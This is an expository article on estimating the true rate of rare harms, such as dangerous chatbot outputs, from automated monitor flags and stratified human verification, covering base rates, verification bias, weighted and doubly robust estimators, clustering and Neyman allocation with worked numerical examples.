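# Estimating the True Rate of Rare Harms from Automated Flags and Stratified Human Verification

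## Why a count of automated flags is not a count of harms

Many organisations need to know how often a rare harm occurs in a stream of events too large for anyone to inspect. A company that runs a chatbot wants to know how many of its answers contain dangerous instructions. A health ministry wants to know how many patients with fever and a rash have measles. Usually, a quick check runs on every event and flags some as suspicious, while a slower, more accurate check, such as a human review or a blood test, covers only a few. When the harm is rare, most of the flags are usually wrong, so their total should not be published as the number of harms. Statisticians in survey sampling and epidemiology have worked for decades on how to make a defensible estimate from many doubtful flags and a few careful checks, and their methods apply to AI systems with little change.

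A *monitor* is a classifier, rule or language model that quickly checks every event and marks some as possibly harmful. Each mark is a *flag*. A *true case* is an event that meets the written definition of the harm, whether or not the monitor flagged it. *Verification* is the slower check that determines whether an event is a true case. Many false flags come from *look-alike events*, which resemble the harm without meeting its definition, as when a novelist asks a chatbot how a character might poison someone. False flags are not always innocuous. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label samples of its content. When experts there re-examined the model's false positives, they typically found borderline material.

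### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Suppose a language model produces 10,000,000 outputs in a month, of which 2,000 are harmful. The monitor flags 20,000 outputs, and the company has enough reviewers to verify 1,000 of those flags. In practice the company would see only the flags and the reviewers' verdicts, but because this example is invented, a table can show the true counts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All outputs |
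|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,920 | 18,080 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,979,920 | 9,980,000 |
| All outputs | 2,000 | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates describe this table, and each has a different denominator. *Prevalence* is the share of all events that are true cases (2,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.02%). *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags (1,920 in 2,000, or 96%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags (18,080 in 9,998,000, or about 0.18%). The *confirmation rate*, also called precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that verification would find to be true cases (1,920 in 20,000, or 9.6%).

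By most standards this is a very good monitor. It flags 24 of every 25 harmful outputs and passes over more than 99.8% of the harmless ones. Yet nine flags in ten are wrong, because there are 4,999 harmless outputs for every harmful one, and a tiny slice of an enormous group is larger than nearly the whole of a small group. The relation between the four rates is Bayes' theorem:

confirmation rate = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

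With the figures above, the top of the fraction is 0.000192 and the bottom is 0.002, which gives 0.096 again.

The effect of rarity is easier to see in odds. The ratio of true flags to false ones equals the ratio of harmful to harmless events multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates the likelihood ratio needed for a flag to be right half the time. It is 9 if one event in ten is a true case, 49 if one in fifty is, and 99 if one in a hundred is. Pollanen studies the scoring tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest, and puts their ratios at roughly 2 to 6. The monitor in the example is far more selective, with a ratio of about 531, but at a prevalence of 0.02% it would need 4,999 for its flags to be right half the time. Rescaling its scores would not help, because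 Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the events in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged.

Security engineers met this problem early, in software that detects network break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that, contrary to earlier belief, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test without considering how rare the condition is.

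### Same monitor, rarer harm

The next example keeps the monitor's sensitivity at 96% and its false positive rate at 0.18%, and changes only the number of harmful outputs among the 10,000,000.

| Harmful outputs | True flags | False flags | All flags | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,200 | 18,047 | 37,247 | 51.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,920 | 18,080 | 20,000 | 9.6% |
| 200 | 192 | 18,083 | 18,275 | 1.1% |
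| 0 | 0 | 18,084 | 18,084 | 0% |

If a company cut its harmful outputs from 2,000 to 200, a 90% reduction, its flag count would fall by less than 9%. If it eliminated harmful outputs altogether, the monitor would still raise 18,084 flags.

The count is a poor measure of trend as well as level, because a rise in false positives can increase it as much as a rise in harm. If the harmful outputs doubled to 4,000, the monitor would raise about 21,916 flags. It would raise the same number if the harmful outputs stayed at 2,000 and the false positive rate rose from 0.18% to 0.20%, perhaps because users had taken up a new harmless topic that the monitor handles badly.

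Developers often test a monitor on a balanced set, half harmful and half harmless, which overstates its precision on live traffic. Given 1,000 outputs of each kind, the monitor in the example would flag 960 of the harmful ones and about 2 of the harmless ones, a confirmation rate of 99.8%. On live traffic, its confirmation rate is 9.6%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the figures from its balanced sets. The AUROC, another common summary, does not depend on prevalence, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work on this difference between summaries based on precision, which change with prevalence, and those based on the ROC curve, which do not.

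A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alerts when the harm is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of runs, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The test set was too small to test a prevalence of 0.1% directly. A calculation from the detector's error rates put the share of correct alerts at that prevalence at 0.4%.

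In the same test, the false positive rate varied with the type of run, although the table above treats it as fixed. The detector flagged 11.8% of benign runs, 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed, and 38.7% of the "hard negatives", the harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Its overall false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of these runs in the traffic. If a company's users change between March and June, its false positive rate can change too, even with the same monitor.

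### Flags, unreviewed flags and the whole stream

In the example, the monitor flags 0.2% of all outputs, but only 0.02% of outputs are harmful, so reporting the flag rate as the harm rate overstates harm tenfold. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of reviewed flags confirmed as harmful can correct for false alarms if the reviewed flags are representative of all flags. The result still leaves out harmful outputs that the monitor didn't flag.

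Of all the flags, 9.6% are true cases, but the share among unverified flags may be quite different, depending on how the company chose which 1,000 flags to review. If it chose at random, reviewers would expect to find about 96 true cases, leaving 1,824 among the other 19,000 flags, which is again 9.6%. But review teams usually start with the worst-looking flags, because their job is to stop harm. Suppose they review the 1,000 flags with the highest monitor scores and find 600 true cases. The remaining 19,000 flags then contain 1,320 true cases, or 6.9%. Someone who applied the reviewers' 60% rate to the unverified flags would report 11,400 more harmful outputs, nearly nine times the real number. People also make the opposite mistake, reporting only the 600 confirmed cases and implicitly treating every unverified flag as harmless.

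Prevalence is the share of all outputs in the stream that are harmful, including those the monitor did not flag. In the example, the monitor misses only 80 harmful outputs, so counting just the 1,920 true flags would give a prevalence of 0.0192%, close enough to 0.02% for almost any purpose. A monitor with a sensitivity of 40% would miss 1,200 harmful outputs, and reviewing its flags, however thoroughly, would not reveal them.

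Prevalence in "the whole stream" depends on whether the stream includes items that were blocked. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe how Facebook estimated prevalence among the items that remained after its classifiers had removed the plainest violations. This is a sensible measure of what users might still see, but it gives a much smaller number than a measure of what people tried to post. If the company in the example blocked every flagged output before delivery, 80 harmful outputs would remain among 9,980,000, a prevalence of 0.0008%, compared with 0.02% among all the outputs the model produced. Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's prevalence after blocking with another's prevalence before blocking does not show which has the safer model.

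### What to count

So far the unit has been the single output, but it could also be the conversation, the user or the view. This choice can change the result by a large factor even when the underlying events are the same. Suppose the 10,000,000 outputs come from 2,000,000 conversations held by 500,000 users, and the 2,000 harmful outputs fall in 1,000 conversations held by 800 users. Harm then affects 0.02% of outputs, 0.05% of conversations and 0.16% of users.

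The share of users affected can be much larger than the share of messages. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages indicated a problem such as psychosis or mania. These figures count signs of distress, not harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. If the affected users write about as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows such a sign; if they write more, the share is smaller. Reporting the share of users instead of the share of messages makes the problem sound seven times worse. The share of users also depends on the period measured. Over a month, more people will have had at least one bad week, while the share of messages may not change.

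Some harms should not be judged from a single output. OpenAI writes of its work on self-harm and harm to others that the signals can be "spread across messages", so a reviewer who reads one reply alone may find nothing wrong with it. The definition of such a harm has to refer to the conversation, and the monitor and the reviewers should both judge conversations. If the monitor flags individual replies while reviewers count harmful conversations, three flagged replies in one conversation are three flags but at most one true case.

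Content platforms must also choose whether to count items or views. Torabi and colleagues count items, so each post has equal weight however many people saw it. Dobi and colleagues count views, arguing that a safety team needs to know what users experienced and that an item may get many views or none. They define prevalence as the day's views of violating items divided by all views that day. Suppose one post in 1,000 is a violation, so the prevalence by items is 0.1%. The prevalence by views is 5% if that post draws 5,000 of the day's 100,000 views, and zero if a moderator removes it before anyone opens it. Views seem the better unit for measuring exposure. A chatbot's answers usually have one reader, so outputs or conversations are more natural units for measuring its behaviour. The running example will continue to use outputs.

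### Measure everything cheaply, verify a sample

Investigators can correct for false flags with a *two-phase design*. They apply a cheap measure to many units, use the results to sort the units into groups called *strata*, and then draw a random sample from each stratum for the accurate measure. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the idea in 1938 as "double sampling" and reprinted the article in his *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952). Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox had brought him the problem at a conference in Washington. They wanted to know, for instance, what families spend on food, which took a long interview by a trained enumerator, while a related characteristic could be measured cheaply for many more families. Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed budget between the two phases. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein extended double sampling to yes-or-no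 classification, using a cheap device that sometimes misclassifies and an expensive one that does not, which is close to the case of a monitor and a reviewer. The company's problem is easier than Neyman's in one respect, because its monitor reads every output and so provides the exact size of each stratum, whereas Neyman's first phase was itself a sample. Epidemiologists use the design to estimate how common a disease is. In *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, Alonzo and Pepe (2003) warn that "verification bias" can distort naive estimates from such data, because the result of the cheap test affects who gets the accurate one. The same bias would have affected the reviewers who took the highest scores first and found 60%.

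## Estimating the true cases among unverified flags

The company in the running example has 20,000 flags and enough reviewers to check 1,000. Before anyone reads a flag, the company sorts them all into three strata by monitor score. It then picks flags at random within each stratum: one in 10 of the high scores, one in 20 of the medium scores and one in 24 of the low scores. The reviewers return these verdicts:

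| Monitor score | Flags | Reviewed | Confirmed | Confirmation rate | Estimated true cases | Of these, unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Medium | 6,000 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 600 | 570 |
| Low | 12,000 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 120 | 115 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 155 | | 1,920 | 1,765 |

The estimated number of harmful flags in a stratum is its confirmation rate multiplied by its number of flags. Reviewers found harm in 60% of the high-scoring flags they read, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 flags in that stratum should be harmful. The medium stratum adds 600 and the low stratum 120, for a total of 1,920. Reviewers have already found 155 of these. The other 1,765 are among the 19,000 unread flags and make up 9.3% of them.

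In symbols, if stratum *h* has N_h flags, of which reviewers read n_h and confirm c_h, then

estimated true cases = Σ N_h × (c_h ÷ n_h)

where Σ means adding up over the strata. Pooling all the reviews would give a very different answer. Reviewers confirmed 155 flags in 1,000, and 15.5% of 20,000 is 3,100, which is 61% too high. High-scoring flags make up 20% of the reviews but only 10% of the flags, so the pooled rate gives them twice their proper weight.

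We can get the same total by counting each confirmed high-scoring flag as 10 true cases, each medium one as 20 and each low one as 24. This shows why the method is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over all the samples the company might have drawn. A harmful flag in the low stratum has a 1 in 24 chance of being sampled and counts as 24 if it is, so on average it counts as one.

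The monitor's scores do not need to be accurate probabilities for this to work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested the estimator on exam questions with known answers, using a language model's stated confidence to form the strata. The models' confidence was often badly wrong, but the estimates of one model's accuracy still centred on its true value of 80.54% over 5,000 repeated draws at each of several sample sizes. Poor scores make the strata less useful, because each one mixes true and false flags, but they do not bias the estimate.

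Weighting matters most when confirmation rates differ widely between strata. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) used the same estimator to check whether people in a face-recognition test also appeared in a training set. Their software flagged 510 people, whom they divided into six bands by how closely the faces matched. Human checkers reviewed 100 of the flags, could judge 58, and confirmed 40. The confirmation rate was 69.0% unweighted and 69.2% weighted by band size. The two figures nearly agree because the rate was about the same in every band except the lowest. In the company's data, the rate ranges from 1% to 60% across strata.

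### The standard error and the interval

The company's estimate equals the true number of harmful flags, 1,920, only because the example's verdicts are invented. An estimate from a real sample would be off by some amount. To find out how much, statisticians often treat the number of true cases in each stratum as fixed and the choice of which flags to verify as the only source of chance. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to algorithms that search medical records for a disease, and its derivation also applies to flags.

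Suppose a stratum has N flags, of which a share *p* are true cases, and reviewers read *n* at random without reading any flag twice. The number they confirm follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and its variance is

Var(c) = n × p(1 − p) × (N − n) ÷ (N − 1)

The estimate multiplies *c* by N ÷ n, so its variance is this quantity multiplied by (N ÷ n)²:

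Var(estimated true cases) = N² × (1 − n/N) × [N ÷ (N − 1)] × p(1 − p) ÷ n

The factor 1 − n/N, the *finite-population correction*, shrinks as reviewers read more of the flags and reaches zero when they have read them all, because nothing is left to estimate. The factor N ÷ (N − 1) is so close to 1 here that the analyst can ignore it. The analyst substitutes the observed confirmation rate for the true *p*, which is unknown.

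Without the finite-population correction, the variances are 4,800 for the high stratum, 10,800 for the medium and 2,851 for the low. The draws in different strata are independent, so the variances add up to 18,451, for a standard error of about 136. The correction lowers it to about 132. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1,662 to 2,178 true cases among all the flags. Subtracting the 155 confirmed cases, which are certain, leaves 1,507 to 2,023 true cases among the 19,000 unverified flags, or 7.9% to 10.6%. The medium stratum accounts for more than half the variance but less than a third of the estimated true cases, so extra reviews there might be especially useful.

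This interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for the low stratum, where reviewers confirmed only five flags. One confirmation more or fewer would change the estimate by 24 cases. Dai and colleagues used the Wilson interval within their bands, which is more accurate for rates near zero. For the low stratum, it runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, or about 51 to 278 true cases. Tang and colleagues instead compute the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. This gives 1,677 to 2,194 for the company's total, slightly higher than the earlier range. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

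Choi and colleagues also give a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normal approximation. In the example, it gives a margin of about 4.4 percentage points, or 888 true cases, more than three times the margin above. The margin is wide because it must hold whatever the confirmation rates are, so it doesn't use the fact that nearly all low-scoring flags are false. This method could be useful when someone needs a firm guarantee, but it discards too much information for routine reporting.

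### Verification bias and the missing-at-random condition

All these intervals assume that the reviewed flags were drawn at random. If the company did not know how the reviewers had chosen their 1,000 flags, it could conclude only that there were between 155 and 19,155 true cases, since anywhere from none to all of the 19,000 unread flags might be harmful. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds. To narrow this range, the company must assume something about how the reviewed flags relate to the rest.

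In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how to correct medical studies in which doctors verify only some patients. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, explains the problem with an invented study of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The screening test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so 170 patients test positive and 830 test negative. Doctors verify every positive patient but only a tenth of the negative ones. The verified patients consist of 80 true positives, 90 false positives, 2 missed cases and 81 healthy patients who tested negative. Based on these 253 patients, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82) and a false positive rate of 53% (90 of 171). The disease appears to have a prevalence of 32% (82 of 253), when the true figure is 10%.

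Begg and Greenes estimate the disease rate for each test result from the verified patients, then apply it to everyone in the study with that result. Here, 80 of the 170 positive patients have the disease, and so do 2 of the 83 verified negative patients. Applying the second rate to all 830 negative patients gives an estimated 20 missed cases, so the corrected total is 100 cases and the corrected sensitivity is 80%. For prevalence, this is the same stratified estimator, with the test results as the strata.

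The correction works if verification is *missing at random*. Within a stratum, a true case must have the same chance of verification as a false flag:

P(verified | true case, stratum) = P(verified | false flag, stratum)

The name "missing at random" is confusing, because the condition allows verification to depend heavily on the monitor's score, as it does in the company's design. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) distinguishes this condition from "missing completely at random", where verification depends on neither the test result nor anything else about the patient. Pooling would be safe in that case. If verification depends on the disease itself even after accounting for everything on record, the data are "missing not at random", and neither pooling nor the correction can be trusted.

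Alonzo reanalyses a heart study that shows how much the correction can depend on this condition. Its 487 patients had chest pain and took a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart under exertion. Only 78 then had the more accurate angiogram: 62.5% of those with a positive echocardiogram and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The echocardiogram's sensitivity was 74.1% among the verified patients, but the Begg and Greenes correction reduces the estimate to 24.0%.

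That figure rests on the assumption that the 28 verified patients with negative results, 15 of whom had heart disease, are typical of all 407 patients with negative results, which seems doubtful. A doctor who orders an invasive procedure after a negative result probably has another reason to worry about the patient. If so, the corrected sensitivity is too low. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, the data are consistent with any sensitivity from about 10% to 83%.

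### When reviewers choose the flags that look worst

Suppose the company keeps its three strata but lets its reviewers decide which flags to open. In the medium stratum they skim the outputs, choose the 300 that look worst, and confirm 90 instead of 30. The estimate for that stratum triples to 1,800, and the total rises to 3,120. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 2,775 to 3,465, far above the true 1,920. The company could not tell from the verdicts or the standard error that the estimate was too high.

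The strata cannot correct this error because the reviewers used information that the monitor's score does not contain. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same distinction in medicine. The confirmation rate at each test result remains unbiased if the result alone determines who gets verified, but becomes biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient.

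If the company knew how strongly the reviewers had favoured harmful flags, it could correct its estimate. A method that Xiao-Hua Zhou published in 1993, which Alonzo summarises, uses λ, a true case's chance of verification divided by a false flag's. In the medium stratum, reviewers read 90 of the 600 true cases (15%) and 210 of the 5,400 false flags (3.9%), so λ is about 3.86. The odds of harm among the reviewed flags are 90 to 210. Dividing them by 3.86 gives odds of 1 to 9, which is the correct rate of 10%. But the company can't calculate λ without the true counts, which it is trying to estimate. If it guessed that λ was 2, it would estimate 1,059 true cases in the stratum, compared with 581 if it guessed 4.

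Choosing flags for review at random removes the need to guess λ. If a random-number generator picks 300 of the 6,000 medium-scoring flags, each has a 5% chance of review whether it is harmful or not, so λ equals 1 by design. Reviewers can still read the worst-looking flags first to stop harm. The company then puts those flags in a separate, fully reviewed stratum and draws its random sample from the rest. In the example, reviewers would count 90 true cases among the 300 worst-looking flags, and the company would use a random sample of the remaining 5,700 to estimate how many of them are true cases, which is actually 510.

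A random draw guarantees the condition only if reviewers reach a verdict on every flag in the sample. Dai and colleagues could not judge 42 of their 100 sampled flags, because the training picture showed no usable face, and they left these out of the calculation. This assumes that the unusable pictures were correct matches as often as the others in the same band, which is probably too generous, because 37 of the 42 were in the two lowest bands, where blank or blurred images had matched many different people. If all 42 were false matches, the weighted confirmation rate would be 51% instead of 69%, and if all were correct, 80%. The published interval of 56.8% to 81.7% does not include this uncertainty. A company whose reviewers cannot decide some cases, or whose users have deleted some conversations, could also report the rate under both assumptions.

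### Five estimators of prevalence

With three strata, predicting the verdicts for unread flags gives the same answer as weighting the verdicts on the flags reviewers read. The two methods can give different answers when the analyst uses information that does not fit into a few strata, such as the exact monitor score together with the topic, language and length of each output. Alonzo and Pepe describe the main methods in a common framework.

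In the formulas below, V is 1 for a reviewed flag and 0 for an unreviewed one, and D is 1 for a true case and 0 for a false flag. The chance that a flag gets reviewed is π, and r is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a flag is a true case, based on everything on record about that flag. Each formula gives the number of true cases among N flags, and dividing by N gives the rate.

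| Estimator | Formula | What must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases only | N × ΣVD ÷ ΣV | Reviewed flags are representative of all flags |
| Full imputation | Σr | The predictions r |
| Imputation of the unverified only | Σ[VD + (1 − V)r] | The predictions r |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Σ(VD ÷ π) | The review probabilities π |
| Doubly robust | Σ[r + V(D − r) ÷ π] | Either r or π |

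Every estimator except the complete-case one allows the review rate to vary with what is on record, provided that verdicts are missing at random. *Complete cases only* is the pooled calculation that gave 3,100. *Full imputation* uses a predicted probability for every flag, even those with a verdict. *Imputation of the unverified only*, also called mean score imputation, keeps the verdicts and predicts the rest. *Inverse-probability weighting* makes each confirmed flag stand for several, as in the first calculation. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used such weights to check a model that read Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Human readers had judged a sample stratified by the model's stated probability.

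The *doubly robust* estimator adds up the predictions for all flags, then uses the verdicts to correct the total. For each reviewed flag, it subtracts the prediction from the verdict and multiplies the difference by a weight, the inverse of the flag's review probability. These weighted differences average out to zero when the predictions are right, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the weighted differences add up, on average, to the gap between the true count and the predicted total, so adding them corrects for errors in the predictions.

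To see this in the company's data, suppose an analyst uses a poor prediction model that gives every flag the pooled rate of 15.5%, for a total of 3,100 true cases. In the high stratum, reviewers confirmed 120 flags where the model predicts 31. The difference of 89, weighted by 10, adds 890. In the medium stratum, they confirmed 16.5 fewer than predicted, which, weighted by 20, subtracts 330. In the low stratum, they confirmed 72.5 fewer, which, weighted by 24, subtracts 1,740. The corrected total is 3,100 + 890 − 330 − 1,740, or 1,920. The next table compares this with the other estimators and shows the result of wrongly giving every reviewed flag a weight of 20.

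| Estimator | Both right | Wrong predictions | Wrong weights | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cases only | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Full imputation | 1,920 | 3,100 | 1,920 | 3,100 |
| Imputation of the unverified only | 1,920 | 3,100 | 1,920 | 3,100 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1,920 | 1,920 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Doubly robust | 1,920 | 1,920 | 1,920 | 3,100 |

Alonzo and Pepe concluded from statistical theory and simulations that the doubly robust estimator, which they call semiparametric efficient, was the best choice for two-phase studies. It was more robust than the alternatives, about as precise, and easy to compute. They then applied it to data on adolescent depression from the Great Smoky Mountains Study in western North Carolina. Researchers in that study had made a definitive diagnosis for adolescents who scored above a screening threshold and for some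 who scored below it.

Vilagut, Martinez-Alonso and colleagues, in *Prevalence Estimators in Two-Phase Studies*, compared imputation, weighting and a combination of the two in simulations and in data on social phobia from six European countries. All three had negligible bias. In the simulations, the combined estimator had a slightly larger variance than the others, but that seems acceptable because the estimator stayed accurate when one of its two models was wrong.

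A company that draws its own random sample needs this protection less than a doctor analysing old records, because it sets the review probabilities itself and so knows them exactly. The company benefits from the doubly robust estimator mainly through its precision. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using a language model's ratings of every item as the predictions, along with human ratings of a random subsample. The known probabilities keep the estimate valid even if the model's ratings are poor. The closer those ratings are to the human ones, the less variance the differences between them add to the estimate.

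Kim works out how many human ratings this could save. When every item has the same chance π of human review, the variance of the estimated average rating is about

(σ² ÷ N) × [1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − π) ÷ π]

where σ² is the variance of the human ratings and R² is the share of it that the language model's ratings explain. If R² is 0.7, a language model that rates 2,000 items and people who rate 65 of them achieve the same precision as people rating 200 items alone. However many items the language model rates, the number of human ratings cannot fall below 60. If R² is zero, the language model saves nothing. A pilot study has to supply the value of R², and a bad estimate of it would leave the study with too few human ratings.

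The number of human labels still limits precision. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a doubly robust estimator to measure how well a language model chose among several answers. With reference labels for all 5,000 prompts, the model scored 21.0% on one measure, with an interval of 18.8% to 23.2%. With labels for a tenth of the prompts, the estimate was 23.2%, with an interval of 17.3% to 29.1%, nearly three times as wide. The doubly robust estimator is closely related to prediction-powered inference, which a later section covers.

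### Flags from the same user or agent run

One user can set off dozens of flags with variations on the same request, and so can one *agent run*, a single task that an AI agent carries out from start to finish. Flags from the same user or run tend to get the same verdict. This doesn't affect the standard error calculated above, because the company draws flags one at a time from a fixed set and wants only to count the true cases in that set. It would affect the standard error if reviewers read whole runs, or if the company wanted to draw conclusions about how its model behaves in general.

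Reading whole runs is tempting, because a reviewer who has worked out the context can judge ten flags almost as quickly as one. But if the flags in a run agree, the tenth verdict adds little to the first. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average number of sampled flags per run and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same run. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives examples for groups of similar test prompts. With a correlation of only 0.1, groups of 10 have a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 have one of 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample.

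Suppose the company's 1,000 reviews covered 100 runs with ten flags each. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 526 independent reviews. If the same design effect applied in every stratum, the standard error before the finite-population correction would rise from 136 to 187. With a correlation of 0.5, the reviews would be worth about 182, and the standard error would be 319. Reading more flags from the same runs would then help very little, because one run can never provide more than 1/ρ effective verdicts, or two in this case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an even lower limit when language models judged the same item repeatedly. In one set of tests, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

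A company should estimate the correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts for the particular harm it is measuring. This can differ a lot from the correlation between the monitor's scores. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median of a score, but about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile.

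An analyst can also calculate the standard error directly from the groups. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests that are variations on 60 originals. It calculates the squared standard error by adding a term for each pair of requests from the same original to the usual figure for independent requests. Each term is the product of the pair's deviations from the overall mean, divided by the square of the number of requests. Pairs that deviate in the same direction increase the error. Another option is the block bootstrap, which *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends for data on conversations. The analyst repeatedly draws whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

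Grouping also affects conclusions about the future, even when reviewers draw flags one at a time. Suppose a single automated account produced 800 of the 1,920 harmful flags. The company's estimate for the month would still be sound. But if the account closed, next month's figure would fall to about 1,120, far below the interval of 1,662 to 2,178, without any change in the model. To estimate how often the model produces harmful outputs for users in general, the company should calculate its standard error with users as the units.

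## Choosing the strata and dividing the reviews among them

The company's sampling fractions were a reasonable guess, and they gave a standard error of 136 true cases before the finite-population correction. With the same 1,000 reviews, the best division among the three strata would have given 126, and a simple random sample of all the flags would have given 186.

### What makes a good stratum

The company must be able to assign every flag to a stratum before review, including the flags nobody will read, because the estimate depends on the size of each stratum. It could stratify by monitor score, topic, language or account age, but not by a reviewer's impression of the output, which exists only for flags that someone has read.

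Among the features that qualify, the best are those that separate true cases from false flags, so that each stratum is as uniform as possible. The variance of a single verdict has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

Here W_h is the share of flags in stratum *h*, p_h is the confirmation rate there, and *p* is the rate among all flags. The first part is the variation within strata and the second is the variation between them. If the company samples each stratum in proportion to its size, the second part does not contribute to the error, because every sample contains the right share of each stratum. In the example the total is 0.0868 and the second part is 0.0298, so stratifying by score removes 34% of the variance. Stratifying by day of the week would remove nothing if 9.6% of flags were true cases every day.

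In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues compared several features for forming strata. Language models and people had already rated how relevant the same documents were to search queries. The researchers drew human ratings one at a time until they could estimate the average difference between model and human ratings to within 0.05. The model's own rating was the best single guide to whether it was right. For one model and collection, a simple random sample needed about 824 human ratings, two strata based on the model's rating needed 302, and six strata that also used the model's stated probability needed 115.

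Adding strata did not always help. In the same test, a seventh stratum raised the number of ratings to 147. When Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, one stratified design with more than 85% of the items in a single stratum needed 3,025 ratings, while a simple random sample needed 1,298. The largest savings may also be somewhat overstated, because the variance formula gives zero for a stratum in which no disagreement has been found yet, so the procedure can stop too early. Averages over ten runs do not show how often the final interval missed the true value.

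### Neyman allocation

Once the strata are fixed, the company has to divide its reviews among them. Without the finite-population correction, the earlier variance formula, added up over the strata, becomes

Var = Σ N_h² S_h² ÷ n_h, where S_h = √[p_h(1 − p_h)]

S_h is the standard deviation of a verdict in stratum *h*. One more review in that stratum lowers the variance by about (N_h S_h ÷ n_h)². Under the company's original division, an extra review would lower it by 24 in the high stratum, 36 in the medium and 6 in the low. Moving one review from the low stratum to the medium would therefore lower the total by about 30. The company should keep moving reviews until an extra one is worth the same everywhere, which happens when N_h S_h ÷ n_h is equal in all strata. This gives *Neyman allocation*, in which each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

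n_h = n × N_h S_h ÷ Σ N_k S_k

| Monitor score | Flags | Confirmation rate | Standard deviation | Flags × standard deviation | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 60% | 0.490 | 980 | 247 |
| Medium | 6,000 | 10% | 0.300 | 1,800 | 453 |
| Low | 12,000 | 1% | 0.099 | 1,194 | 300 |
| All | 20,000 | | | 3,974 | 1,000 |

The minimum variance is 3,974² / 1,000, or about 15,791, which gives a standard error of 126. The high stratum has the largest sampling fraction, about one in 8, but the medium stratum gets the most reviews because it is three times as large and its verdicts are still hard to predict.

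Neyman published this rule in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), four years before his article on double sampling. As *Sample survey theory and methods* explains, the rule departed from the statistician Arthur Bowley's view that every unit should have an equal chance of selection. The next table compares four ways of using the 1,000 reviews, again without the finite-population correction.

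| Division | High | Medium | Low | True cases reviewers expect to find | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 300 | about 600 | 96 | 186 |
| Proportional | 100 | 300 | 600 | 96 | 151 |
| Original | 200 | 300 | 500 | 155 | 136 |
| Neyman | 247 | 453 | 300 | 196 | 126 |

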